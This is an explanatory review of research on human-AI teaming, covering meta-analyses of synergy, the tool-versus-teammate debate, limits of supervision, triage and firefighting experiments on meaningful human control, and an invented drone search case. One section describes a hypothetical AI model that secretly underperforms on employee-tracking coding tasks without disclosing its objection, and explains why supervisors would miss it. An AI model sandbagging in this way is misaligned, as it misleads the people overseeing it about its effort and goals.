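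The pooled results fit this explanation. The combination beat both people and AI working alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). A rule that a person must make the final decision can therefore reduce accuracy as machines improve. There may still be legal or moral reasons for the rule, as there are when the decision is whether to release a weapon.

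These experiments are better evidence about advice than about teams. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That is about level 4 on the scale of automation, one level below O'Neill's threshold for a team. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but too uncertain to rule out a loss.

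The analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, because there would be no score to compare. This excludes some of the best reasons to form a team. A robot that needs help to recognise a door handle and an operator who can't enter the building might be able to search it together, although neither could alone.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* also challenges the pessimistic reading. It reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies where people found out whether their answers had been right. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people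 need to see the outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. The studies that offered feedback may have differed in other ways, so the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

### Newer models and physical robots

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents did most of the work of finding papers and extracting results, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

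| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results compared with a person alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average difference from a person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Results compared with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| Average difference from the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern is the same even though the studies are almost entirely different. The margins of error overlap and the tasks differ, so the larger loss doesn't show that people and AI have become worse at working together. The analysis also doesn't show how people do with the best models of late 2026, because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which usually appear well after researchers have chosen a model and run their experiment.

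Fewer than one in ten of the 2026 results included a score for the AI alone. Most of these studies can therefore show that AI helped people, but not that people working with AI did better than the AI alone.

Combinations of people and AI did better on both comparisons when they had some division of labour, such as handling different subtasks. This supports the idea, common to the Fitts list and human-autonomy teaming, that members should have distinct jobs. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis for future experiments, since tasks that are easy to divide may also be easier in other ways.

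Research in health care has found similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and others of 52 studies, in which clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. The paper also describes a randomised study of screening patients for cancer trials. People working with AI were as accurate as people reviewing the records manually but much faster, which a hospital could reasonably count as a success.

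Research with robots is at an earlier stage. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* reports a 2026 experiment in which 28 people used brain signals to direct robots that help with everyday activities. Participants reported a much lower workload when the robots were fully automated than when they shared control or controlled the robots manually. Sharing control was not measurably easier than manual control. Partial help may not reduce effort as designers expect, because a person who shares control still has to pay attention.

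*When robots reshape teams*, another study from 2026, put a person or a robot in the navigator's role of a search-and-rescue team. An experimenter secretly operated the robot, choosing its instructions from a recorded list. The person and the robot offered the same information, which lets researchers study how people react to a robot because it is a robot. But the navigator spoke only when a teammate used a set phrase to ask for suggestions, so neither the person nor the robot could show the anticipation that the drone software lacked.

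Other researchers have moved beyond single laboratory sessions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 military cadets worked on command exercises for three months, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) examines trust using data from real flights of a small two-seat aeroplane, whose pilot could switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. Those flights were originally made to develop the autopilot, so they were not a controlled comparison of a human-machine crew with an all-human one.

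### Whether a machine can be a teammate

A mixed team could perform well even if the machine were only a good tool, but many researchers describe the machine as a teammate. Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, write that technology can increasingly be a "full-fledged team member" and not just equipment that people supervise. The army vehicles they were studying fit this description poorly. A crewed vehicle would travel with two robotic ones, and two people in the crewed vehicle would operate each robot.

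In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people may therefore find them untrustworthy and reject them from their teams. They recommended looking for other ways to organise groups of people and robots.

People readily treat machines socially. In a 1996 experiment that O'Neill and colleagues describe, Nass and others had people work with a computer and made some of them depend on it for their results. Those people saw the computer as more like themselves, found its information friendlier and better, and went along with it more than the others did. They were responding to their dependence on the computer, so their reaction is not evidence that it had the qualities of a human teammate.

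*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) says that autonomous systems lack vulnerability. A person who relies on a teammate can be hurt, disappointed or killed if that teammate fails, while autonomous systems "have nothing to lose, and nothing to gain". Engineers often replace vulnerability with risk, which they can express as a probability, but this leaves out that only the person can be harmed.

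Shared vulnerability gives people a reason to trust one another. Two firefighters in a burning building both want the floor to hold. A robot that reports the floor is safe has no such stake in being right, so a firefighter has to rely on its record. A good record may be a better reason for confidence than shared danger, since frightened people make mistakes. But the record covers only the kinds of floor on which the robot has been tested.

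A machine can still meet O'Neill's definition of a team member, which doesn't require the capacity to suffer. The disagreement is partly about how much the word "teammate" should imply. The word is dangerous if it leads operators to expect a robot to notice when they are in trouble and nobody has built the robot to do that.

Calling a machine a teammate can also have useful effects. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* describes an experiment by Walliser and others in which people worked with a human or autonomous partner, which the researchers presented as either a teammate or a tool to direct. People collaborated more with a partner presented as a teammate and sent it more messages about the task. But they sent acknowledgements and messages about performance only to human partners, even when the autonomous system was presented as a teammate.

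### Tools under human control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) writes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that computers are "not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", and names Johnson's coactive design as an example of the mistake of treating them that way. He thinks designers who stop imagining a partner will make better use of what computers have and people lack, such as advanced sensors and powerful machinery.

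He also blames the ten-level scale of automation for suggesting that a machine can do more only if the person controls less. He replaces it with two separate scales, one for automation and one for human control:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | A surgical robot that helps a surgeon cut more precisely |
| Low human control | A clock, a mousetrap, a landmine | An airbag, a pacemaker |

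Shneiderman usually wants designers to aim for the top right of this table. He accepts low human control for devices like airbags, which have to act before anyone could decide, but only if they have been extensively tested.

He warns against both too much automation and too much human control. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system relied on one sensor, and its designers believed it could not fail. They left it out of the pilots' manual, and nobody trained the pilots to override it. Too much human control allows people to make deadly mistakes, so jet engines have a safeguard that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor indicates that the plane is on the ground. Fitts and colleagues proposed this kind of protection in 1951, when they wanted machines to monitor people.

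Automation and human control can both be high because they usually apply to different decisions. In robotic surgery, for example, the surgeon chooses where to cut and the robot makes the cut steadier. They still conflict when they apply to the same decision. If an aircraft can block reverse thrust, the pilot doesn't fully control the thrust. Shneiderman's table therefore doesn't replace function allocation, because someone still has to work out which decisions belong to the person and which to the machine.

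His view is also closer to Johnson's than he suggests. Johnson's operator in the hose task could preview and change each of the robot's movements, which is high automation under high human control, although Johnson designed the system by asking how two partners depend on each other. For a task like this, designing a tool and designing a teammate may produce much the same machine.

The choice between tool and teammate matters more when the machine could offer information or objections that nobody has asked for. People expect a colleague, but not a drill, to tell them that they are drilling into the wrong wall. The drone experiment suggests that a team does much worse when one member only responds to requests, so a designer who wants a good tool may still have to build in some of a teammate's behavior, such as offering information unprompted.

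### Responsibility for the team's mistakes

Another objection is that calling a machine a teammate blurs responsibility. Members of a team usually share the credit and the blame, but nobody can punish a machine in a way that matters to it, or make it compensate a victim. If people assign a third of the blame for an accident to a robot, nobody may be held accountable for that third. Shneiderman wants designs that make human responsibility clearer, and he recommends keeping logs like those from a flight recorder so that investigators can find out what happened.

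Some evidence suggests that a machine's presentation affects how people assign blame. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 people guided simulated aircraft past enemy fire while a virtual agent recommended routes. They trusted the agent more and blamed it less when it was human-like and had a low rank. A designer can change an agent's rank and appearance without changing the quality of its recommendations. The study was small and needs repeating, but it supports the worry that a company could influence who gets the blame through the appearance and rank it gives its software.

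Calling the machine a tool doesn't solve the problem. Nobody described the Patriot missile system as a colleague, yet its operators could still become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for decisions they barely controlled. Assigning responsibility fairly depends on what each person knew and could have changed. An organisation can record that and name a responsible person in advance, whatever it calls the machine.

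### Whether supervision is enough

Anyone who treats a capable machine as a tool needs a way to supervise it. Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervision alone is a poor way to control systems built on foundation models, both because supervisors lose track of the situation or come to trust the machine too much, and because the machines have changed.

Sheridan's supervisor plans a task, teaches it to the computer and then mostly watches. People direct a foundation model by typing instructions on almost any subject throughout the work, so teaching and monitoring no longer happen at separate times. The company that provides the model may also update it while people are using it, so an operator who has learned its weaknesses may then face different ones.

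A fixed division of tasks also works badly when conditions change. To address this, Siebert and others propose listing the conditions in which a system may operate and requiring a responsible person to step in when those conditions aren't met. The list might be short for a delivery robot on a factory floor. Tsamados and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a complete list for a complicated environment, where some of the important conditions are unknown.

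They add that supervisors tend to focus on a system's technical performance and pay less attention to other risks, such as legal ones. For example, an AI model that summarises intelligence reports quickly and accurately might use information that its operator has no legal right to use, and a supervisor who checks only the quality of the summaries would miss this.

Tsamados and colleagues conclude that control should come from people and AI systems acting together. Their criticisms of supervision are convincing but don't show that teaming would work better. People can also trust a partner too much, and may be more likely to do so if the partner is friendlier. The best evidence for teaming comes from the experiments that favoured middle levels of automation, where people took part in the work instead of only watching.

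Sharing control also requires more of the machine than supervision does. A supervisor can in principle control a machine that doesn't share the supervisor's goals, by checking its work and stopping it. A machine that acts as a partner in keeping the work safe has to pursue the same goal as the person, or at least signal when it doesn't.

### A partner that hides its objections

A machine could fail to meet that condition without anyone noticing. Suppose a company gives an AI model the same 100 coding tasks twice, first with instructions that the code will track parcels, then with instructions that it will track employees. The model completes 30 tasks in the parcel version and 20 in the employee version, and it doesn't say that it is doing worse work. The same gap appears whenever the company repeats the test.

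The tasks are identical, so they can't be harder the second time. Suppose the cause is that training has made the model tend to avoid work that could invade people's privacy. The company might well accept an open refusal on those grounds.

A machine doesn't have to agree with every order to be a good teammate, but it does have to be honest when it disagrees. A human colleague who objects to a project can say so, and the team can then change the plan, explain it better or find someone else. If the colleague only pretends to try, the team is left with a poor result and a false belief about why it failed.

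The example is also a problem for the Fitts list. A designer who measured the model on the parcel tasks and assumed it would do as well on the employee tasks would expect 30 finished tasks and get 20. The model can do the work, but how much it does depends on the purpose stated in the instructions.

Supervision might not solve the problem either. The tasks are hard enough that the model leaves 70 of them unfinished even when it isn't holding back, so one more failure would look normal to someone who saw only the results. The company can measure the gap only because it gave the model the same tasks under different descriptions, and few people who work with an AI model have a reason to do that. Without such a test, the model could stay on the team while its colleagues went on believing that it shared their goal.

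## The same task divided in different ways

An organisation that doubts whether an AI system shares its goals can still choose how much the system decides. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) compared three such choices in an experiment on triage, the task of deciding which patients get scarce medical care.

They ran it in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon run out of beds for COVID-19 patients. Twenty-one people with no medical background played the doctor in a simulated emergency unit. In each round, they had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, to a ward or home. There were only three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, and patients could get worse while they waited. Participants had a simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines, which didn't settle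 every case.

Everyone did one round alone and then three rounds with a software agent, in random order:

| Design | The agent's part | The participant's part |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | Decided on every patient |
| Advice | Gave statistics and a recommendation for each patient | Decided on every patient |
| Divided work | Decided on some of the patients | Assigned those patients to the agent and decided on the rest |
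| Autonomy | Decided on every patient | Gave instructions beforehand, then watched |

The instructions came from a short questionnaire that asked whether a patient's age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a bed, and in which direction. The agent combined the answers with the guidelines into a score, and sent anyone above a threshold to intensive care if a bed was free.

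### Measuring control

Van den Bosch and colleagues split meaningful human control, the kind a person can really exercise, into three parts:

- Subjective control is how far participants felt in control. The researchers also asked how content they were with the decisions on four randomly chosen patients.
- Normative control is whether the team's decisions followed the guidelines. An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience judged this in advance for every patient.
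- Moral control is whether the decisions matched the values that the participant had stated in the questionnaire.

The clearest result was in how often teams followed the guidelines, which they did in 54 percent of decisions across all rounds. They followed them most often when they divided the patients, and next most often when the agent gave advice. Teams with the autonomous agent followed them significantly less often than either, and no more often than participants working alone. More simulated patients also survived when teams divided the patients or the agent gave advice.

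On this measure, the person and the agent did better together than either did alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues found is unusual. Some of the improvement over working alone may come from practice, because everyone did the unaided round first. But practice can't explain why the autonomous agent did worse than the other two designs, because the three designs were tried in random order.

Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the designs, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Participants could not change the autonomous agent's decisions, so if they really felt about equally in control across the designs, such ratings are a poor test of control.

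The measure of moral control failed because people's stated values did not predict their own decisions. Scores were close to zero in every round, even when participants worked alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues think that direct questions about values did not make people reflect deeply enough. The experiment is also a weak test of giving a machine its instructions in advance, as supporters of meaningful human command propose, because the autonomous agent acted on answers that did not predict what the person who gave them would do.

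The measure based on guidelines also has problems. The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. A participant who put a very ill but fit patient on a ward, to save the last intensive-care bed for someone sicker, would have counted as breaking the guidelines. In the divided design, the agent itself made some of the decisions that followed the guidelines. The measure therefore reflects how well the team behaved more than how much the person controlled it.

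### How professionals reacted

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes how seven health-care professionals reacted to an earlier version of the three designs, which they tried while thinking aloud. All seven found the autonomous agent uncomfortable to work with. Three preferred the advice design, and two wanted a mixture of advice and divided work.

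In this version the agent proposed how to divide the patients, and the professional could overrule it. Most professionals found it hard to keep track because they felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own. The substitution assumption fails here because both members of the team were drawing on the same beds, so every bed the agent filled was one the professional could no longer use.

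In the advice design, professionals made every decision, but many changed their minds when the agent disagreed. They thought its advice reflected what doctors in general would do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice was actually based on the choices of ten non-experts. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a thesis on a similar triage task, also reports that people who received advice from a biased agent, without explanations, were not resilient to its bias.

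Another way to divide moral decisions is to let the machine choose which ones to hand to a person. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested this with 72 people in simulated firefighting. The agent estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a badly injured victim. It left the more sensitive decisions to the person and made the rest itself, though the person could take over any of those.

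Each participant worked with two agents, one of which made more of the decisions. People trusted the less autonomous agent more on moral matters, agreed with it more and had more meaningful control over it. They also took back more decisions when the agents explained the possible consequences. An explanation can therefore change who makes a decision, even if the formal rules stay the same.

### Team design patterns

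The triage designs are examples of team design patterns, a notation that researchers at the Dutch institute TNO use to draw who does what and who supervises whom. Each pattern is a reusable solution to a common problem in teamwork. Van der Waa and colleagues explain the main symbols:

- A round figure is a person and a rectangular one is a machine.
- A block is a task. Whoever does the task holds the block up, and two figures share a task by holding up the same block.
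- A dashed arrow from one figure to another means that the first is watching the second.
- A red block is a task that involves moral values, and a blue block is one that doesn't.
- A series of frames shows how the arrangement changes over time.

An earlier paper, *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020), also marks who starts each change. It puts every drawing in a table with the pattern's requirements, advantages and disadvantages.

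*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a drone that watches an area from low altitude. The first frame shows the drone holding up a blue block while a person watches. The person then notices civilians below, and in the second frame holds up a red block, which stands for the decision whether a thorough search matters more than the civilians' privacy.

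The designer could also put the red block first. Before the flight, the person would rule that the drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone would follow that rule by itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, and a decision made during the flight realtime control. People have more time to think with prior control, but they know less about the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and leaving room for last-minute changes.

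Drawing each stage can reveal work a designer might forget. In *Teaming up with information agents*, van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht (2021) put a separate handover stage between manual and autonomous work. Even in their most autonomous pattern, the person keeps a little attention on the machine in case they have to take over.

The notation can express all three frameworks. The Fitts list needs only one frame, in which the person and the machine each hold up the blocks they are better at. In manned-unmanned teaming, the person watches the machine and holds up the command blocks in every frame. A drawing of human-autonomy teaming has some shared blocks, arrows that run both ways, and changes that either the person or the machine can start.

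However, a drawing doesn't show why each role was assigned. If a person chooses where to search and a drone flies there, the drawing is the same whether the designer compared their abilities using the Fitts list or followed a rule about command. If the drone's software became better than the person at choosing, only the designer using the Fitts list would change the drawing.

The symbols are also biased towards one side of the argument. A heart on a figure means the person or machine has a model of moral values. Every person gets a full heart, while a machine may have half a heart or none. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that a machine without a heart can't do moral tasks as people can. They include a pattern for a machine that makes moral decisions by itself, but they call the idea controversial and the technology immature.

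The drawings also don't measure how much effort coordination takes. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human-Robot Coordination* (2025) proposes a different kind of diagram for this, which treats an operator's awareness of a robot's battery level as a resource and keeping team members coordinated as work someone has to do.

### A constructed case: three drones and a missing walker

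In this invented case, a walker is missing in a mountain valley, and it will be dark in two hours. One rescuer has three drones that can plan routes, avoid obstacles and pick out warm shapes on the ground with heat cameras. A ground party is ready to go wherever the rescuer sends it.

The equipment is the same under each framework, but the division of work differs:

| Moment | Fitts list | Manned-unmanned teaming | Human-autonomy teaming |
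|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The software plans the routes, and the rescuer judges where the walker went | The rescuer sets the search areas and limits | The rescuer and the software plan together, and the rescuer approves the result |
| Ambiguous sighting | Whichever is better at identifying warm shapes decides | The rescuer decides | The drone explains its doubts, the rescuer adds information, and the rescuer decides |
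| Lost radio link | The software carries on with its own tasks, and nobody does the rescuer's | The drone follows a recovery plan that the rescuer chose before take-off | The drone decides within limits that the rescuer agreed to before take-off |
| Overloaded rescuer | Nothing changes, unless the allocation is adaptive | The rescuer still decides everything | The software takes over routine decisions and informs the rescuer |

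#### Planning

The Fitts list gives a sensible division at this stage. The software can work out in seconds how three drones should cover the valley before dark, and the rescuer can phone the walker's family and judge where he was heading. But this division relies on tests of the software. If the manufacturer ran them on open moorland, the results are a poor guide to how well the software will find someone in the pine wood at the top of the valley.

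Under manned-unmanned teaming, the rescuer chooses the search areas. Suppose the rescuer sends all three drones along the marked path. Software with records of past searches might have suggested sending one up the stream. The rescuer could accept that suggestion, but the rule about command doesn't require the designer to build such software.

In human-autonomy teaming, the rescuer and the software would share information. The rescuer might say that the walker has a bad knee, and the software would give less weight to steep ground. Together they would also set rules for when a drone should interrupt. This takes time, and a word like "searched" may still mean one thing to the rescuer and another in the software. If the software marks an area as searched once a drone has flown over it, the search would miss a walker hidden by trees.

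#### An ambiguous sighting

Forty minutes later, a drone detects a warm shape under some trees, which could be a person or a sheep. In tests, the software identified such shapes correctly 90 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for rescuers. Under the Fitts list, the software therefore makes the decision. It classifies the shape as a sheep, and the drone flies on. But the rescuer, who had no part in the decision, has heard from the farmer that there have been no sheep on this slope for a week, which would have changed the answer.

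Manned-unmanned teaming would let the rescuer use the farmer's information. The drone sends a picture and circles until the rescuer decides. But if the software has already filtered this shape out as a sheep, the rescuer never sees it.

A drone designed as a teammate would report the shape and its level of uncertainty, and offer to fly lower. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) models drone software that works somewhat like this. People can see the state of its tasks, and the software can flag particular states for their attention.

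The designer still has to decide how much to flag. Suppose there are 40 warm shapes in the valley and the rescuer needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take 20 minutes. If the software flagged only the six that it rated at least 20 percent likely to be a person, checking would take 3 minutes, but the walker could be among the other 34.

#### A lost radio link

The second drone flies behind a ridge and loses its link just as it detects another warm shape. Under the Fitts list, the result depends on whether the software or the rescuer had the job of deciding to leave the planned route. The drone can investigate if the job was the software's, but otherwise it flies past, because the rescuer has no link through which to redirect it.

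Under manned-unmanned teaming, the rescuer makes this decision before take-off by choosing a recovery plan, which has the drone climb to a set height and fly home. The drone may be leaving the walker behind, and the rescuer won't know about the shape until the link returns.

With human-autonomy teaming, the rescuer might have agreed that a drone without a link can spend five minutes investigating a shape before it climbs to regain contact. This could save the walker's life. But suppose another drone finds the walker, badly hurt, somewhere else during those five minutes. The rescuer calls a helicopter and orders all the drones to land. The drone behind the ridge doesn't receive the order, so it keeps pursuing the agreed but now outdated goal, flying low and perhaps in the helicopter's path.

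The recovery plan is safer in this situation. The drone would still be in the air, but the rescuer could tell the helicopter pilot its route and height. In the study by van Diggelen and colleagues, eight soldiers worked with a simulated robot dog on a search-and-rescue mission. They said that not knowing what the robot was doing out of sight made them feel less in control.

#### An overloaded rescuer

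Suppose nobody has found the walker yet and the wind is getting stronger. The ground party wants directions, one drone is low on battery, another has spotted a new shape, and the third needs a new route around a power line. The original Fitts list doesn't help, because it compared the rescuer with the software before the search began. An adaptive version could give some of these decisions to the software, but only if something detects that the rescuer is overloaded.

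Under manned-unmanned teaming, all four requests go to the rescuer. If each takes 40 seconds, the last one waits two minutes. The rescuer could clear the queue faster by approving every request without reading it, but would then be in command without making the decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that a person who supervises a machine can become an "ethical scapegoat", much like Elish's moral crumple zone.

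In human-autonomy teaming, the software could bring the first drone home, send the third around the power line and show the rescuer the new shape. It would also report what it had done. But it might give the shape priority over the ground party's call when the party is walking towards a cliff in fog, because software that monitors only the drones lacks the information to judge which is more urgent.

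Some soldiers in the robot study said that human control mattered, but they didn't want to have to approve many of the robot's actions. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest more prior control as one solution. In the valley, the rescuer could decide before take-off that a drone with a low battery always comes home. This decision suits prior control because the right answer will rarely change during the search. The decision whether to keep investigating a warm shape is less suitable, as the example of the drone behind the ridge showed.

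### Comparing and combining the frameworks

| | Fitts list | Manned-unmanned teaming | Human-autonomy teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for assigning roles | Ability at each task | Whether the member is a person or a machine | How the members' work depends on each other |
| Assumed human role | Does the tasks people do better | Commands | Works as a teammate, often as the leader |
| Assumed machine role | Does the tasks machines do better | Carries out orders | Works as a partly self-directed teammate |
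| When roles may change | When someone compares abilities again, or during the task in adaptive versions | When someone changes the rule. A handover moves command from one person to another | During the task, within agreed limits |
| Who answers for errors | The list doesn't specify anyone | The person in command and those above them | People, but shared work can make it unclear which ones |
| Typical failure | The designer separates tasks that affect each other | The commander lacks the time or information to decide | The members misunderstand each other, or coordination takes too much attention |

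The last column simplifies the machine's role. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) describes three views of intelligent machines. Some researchers see them as very capable tools and others as teammates. A third group finds both comparisons misleading and instead studies the "joint activity" of people and machines. Johnson's coactive design fits this third view well, because a designer can analyse how a rescuer and a drone depend on each other without deciding whether the drone is a teammate.

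A designer can also combine the frameworks. In the valley, only the rescuer could decide when to end the search, where to send the ground party and when to clear the air for a helicopter, however good the software became. The software would fly the drones and plan their routes because it does both better than the rescuer. The rescuer and the drones would share the work of checking warm shapes. This arrangement keeps the rescuer's authority fixed while allowing the division of tasks under it to change.

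For *Team Design Patterns for Participatory Development of First Response Human-Agent Teaming* (Beuker, Mioch and Neerincx, 2021), 19 firefighters with leading roles answered an online survey about accidents involving dangerous gas. 74 percent would let an agent decide and act by itself when warning team members in the danger zone, but 74 percent wanted it only to give advice on alerting the public. They answered without the pressure of a real accident, but their answers suggest that a team may need different rules for different decisions.

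A team can set such rules in advance. The thesis *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* describes agreements between a first responder, a team leader and an AI agent. They cover whom to involve in a decision, how to notify people and whether a task should pass from a person to a robot.

In the valley, the rescuer has the authority to clear the air, but a drone behind a ridge can't receive the order, so the agreement would have to cover that case. One solution is to keep a route free for helicopters from the start and forbid any drone without a link to enter it, even to investigate a shape that might be the walker.
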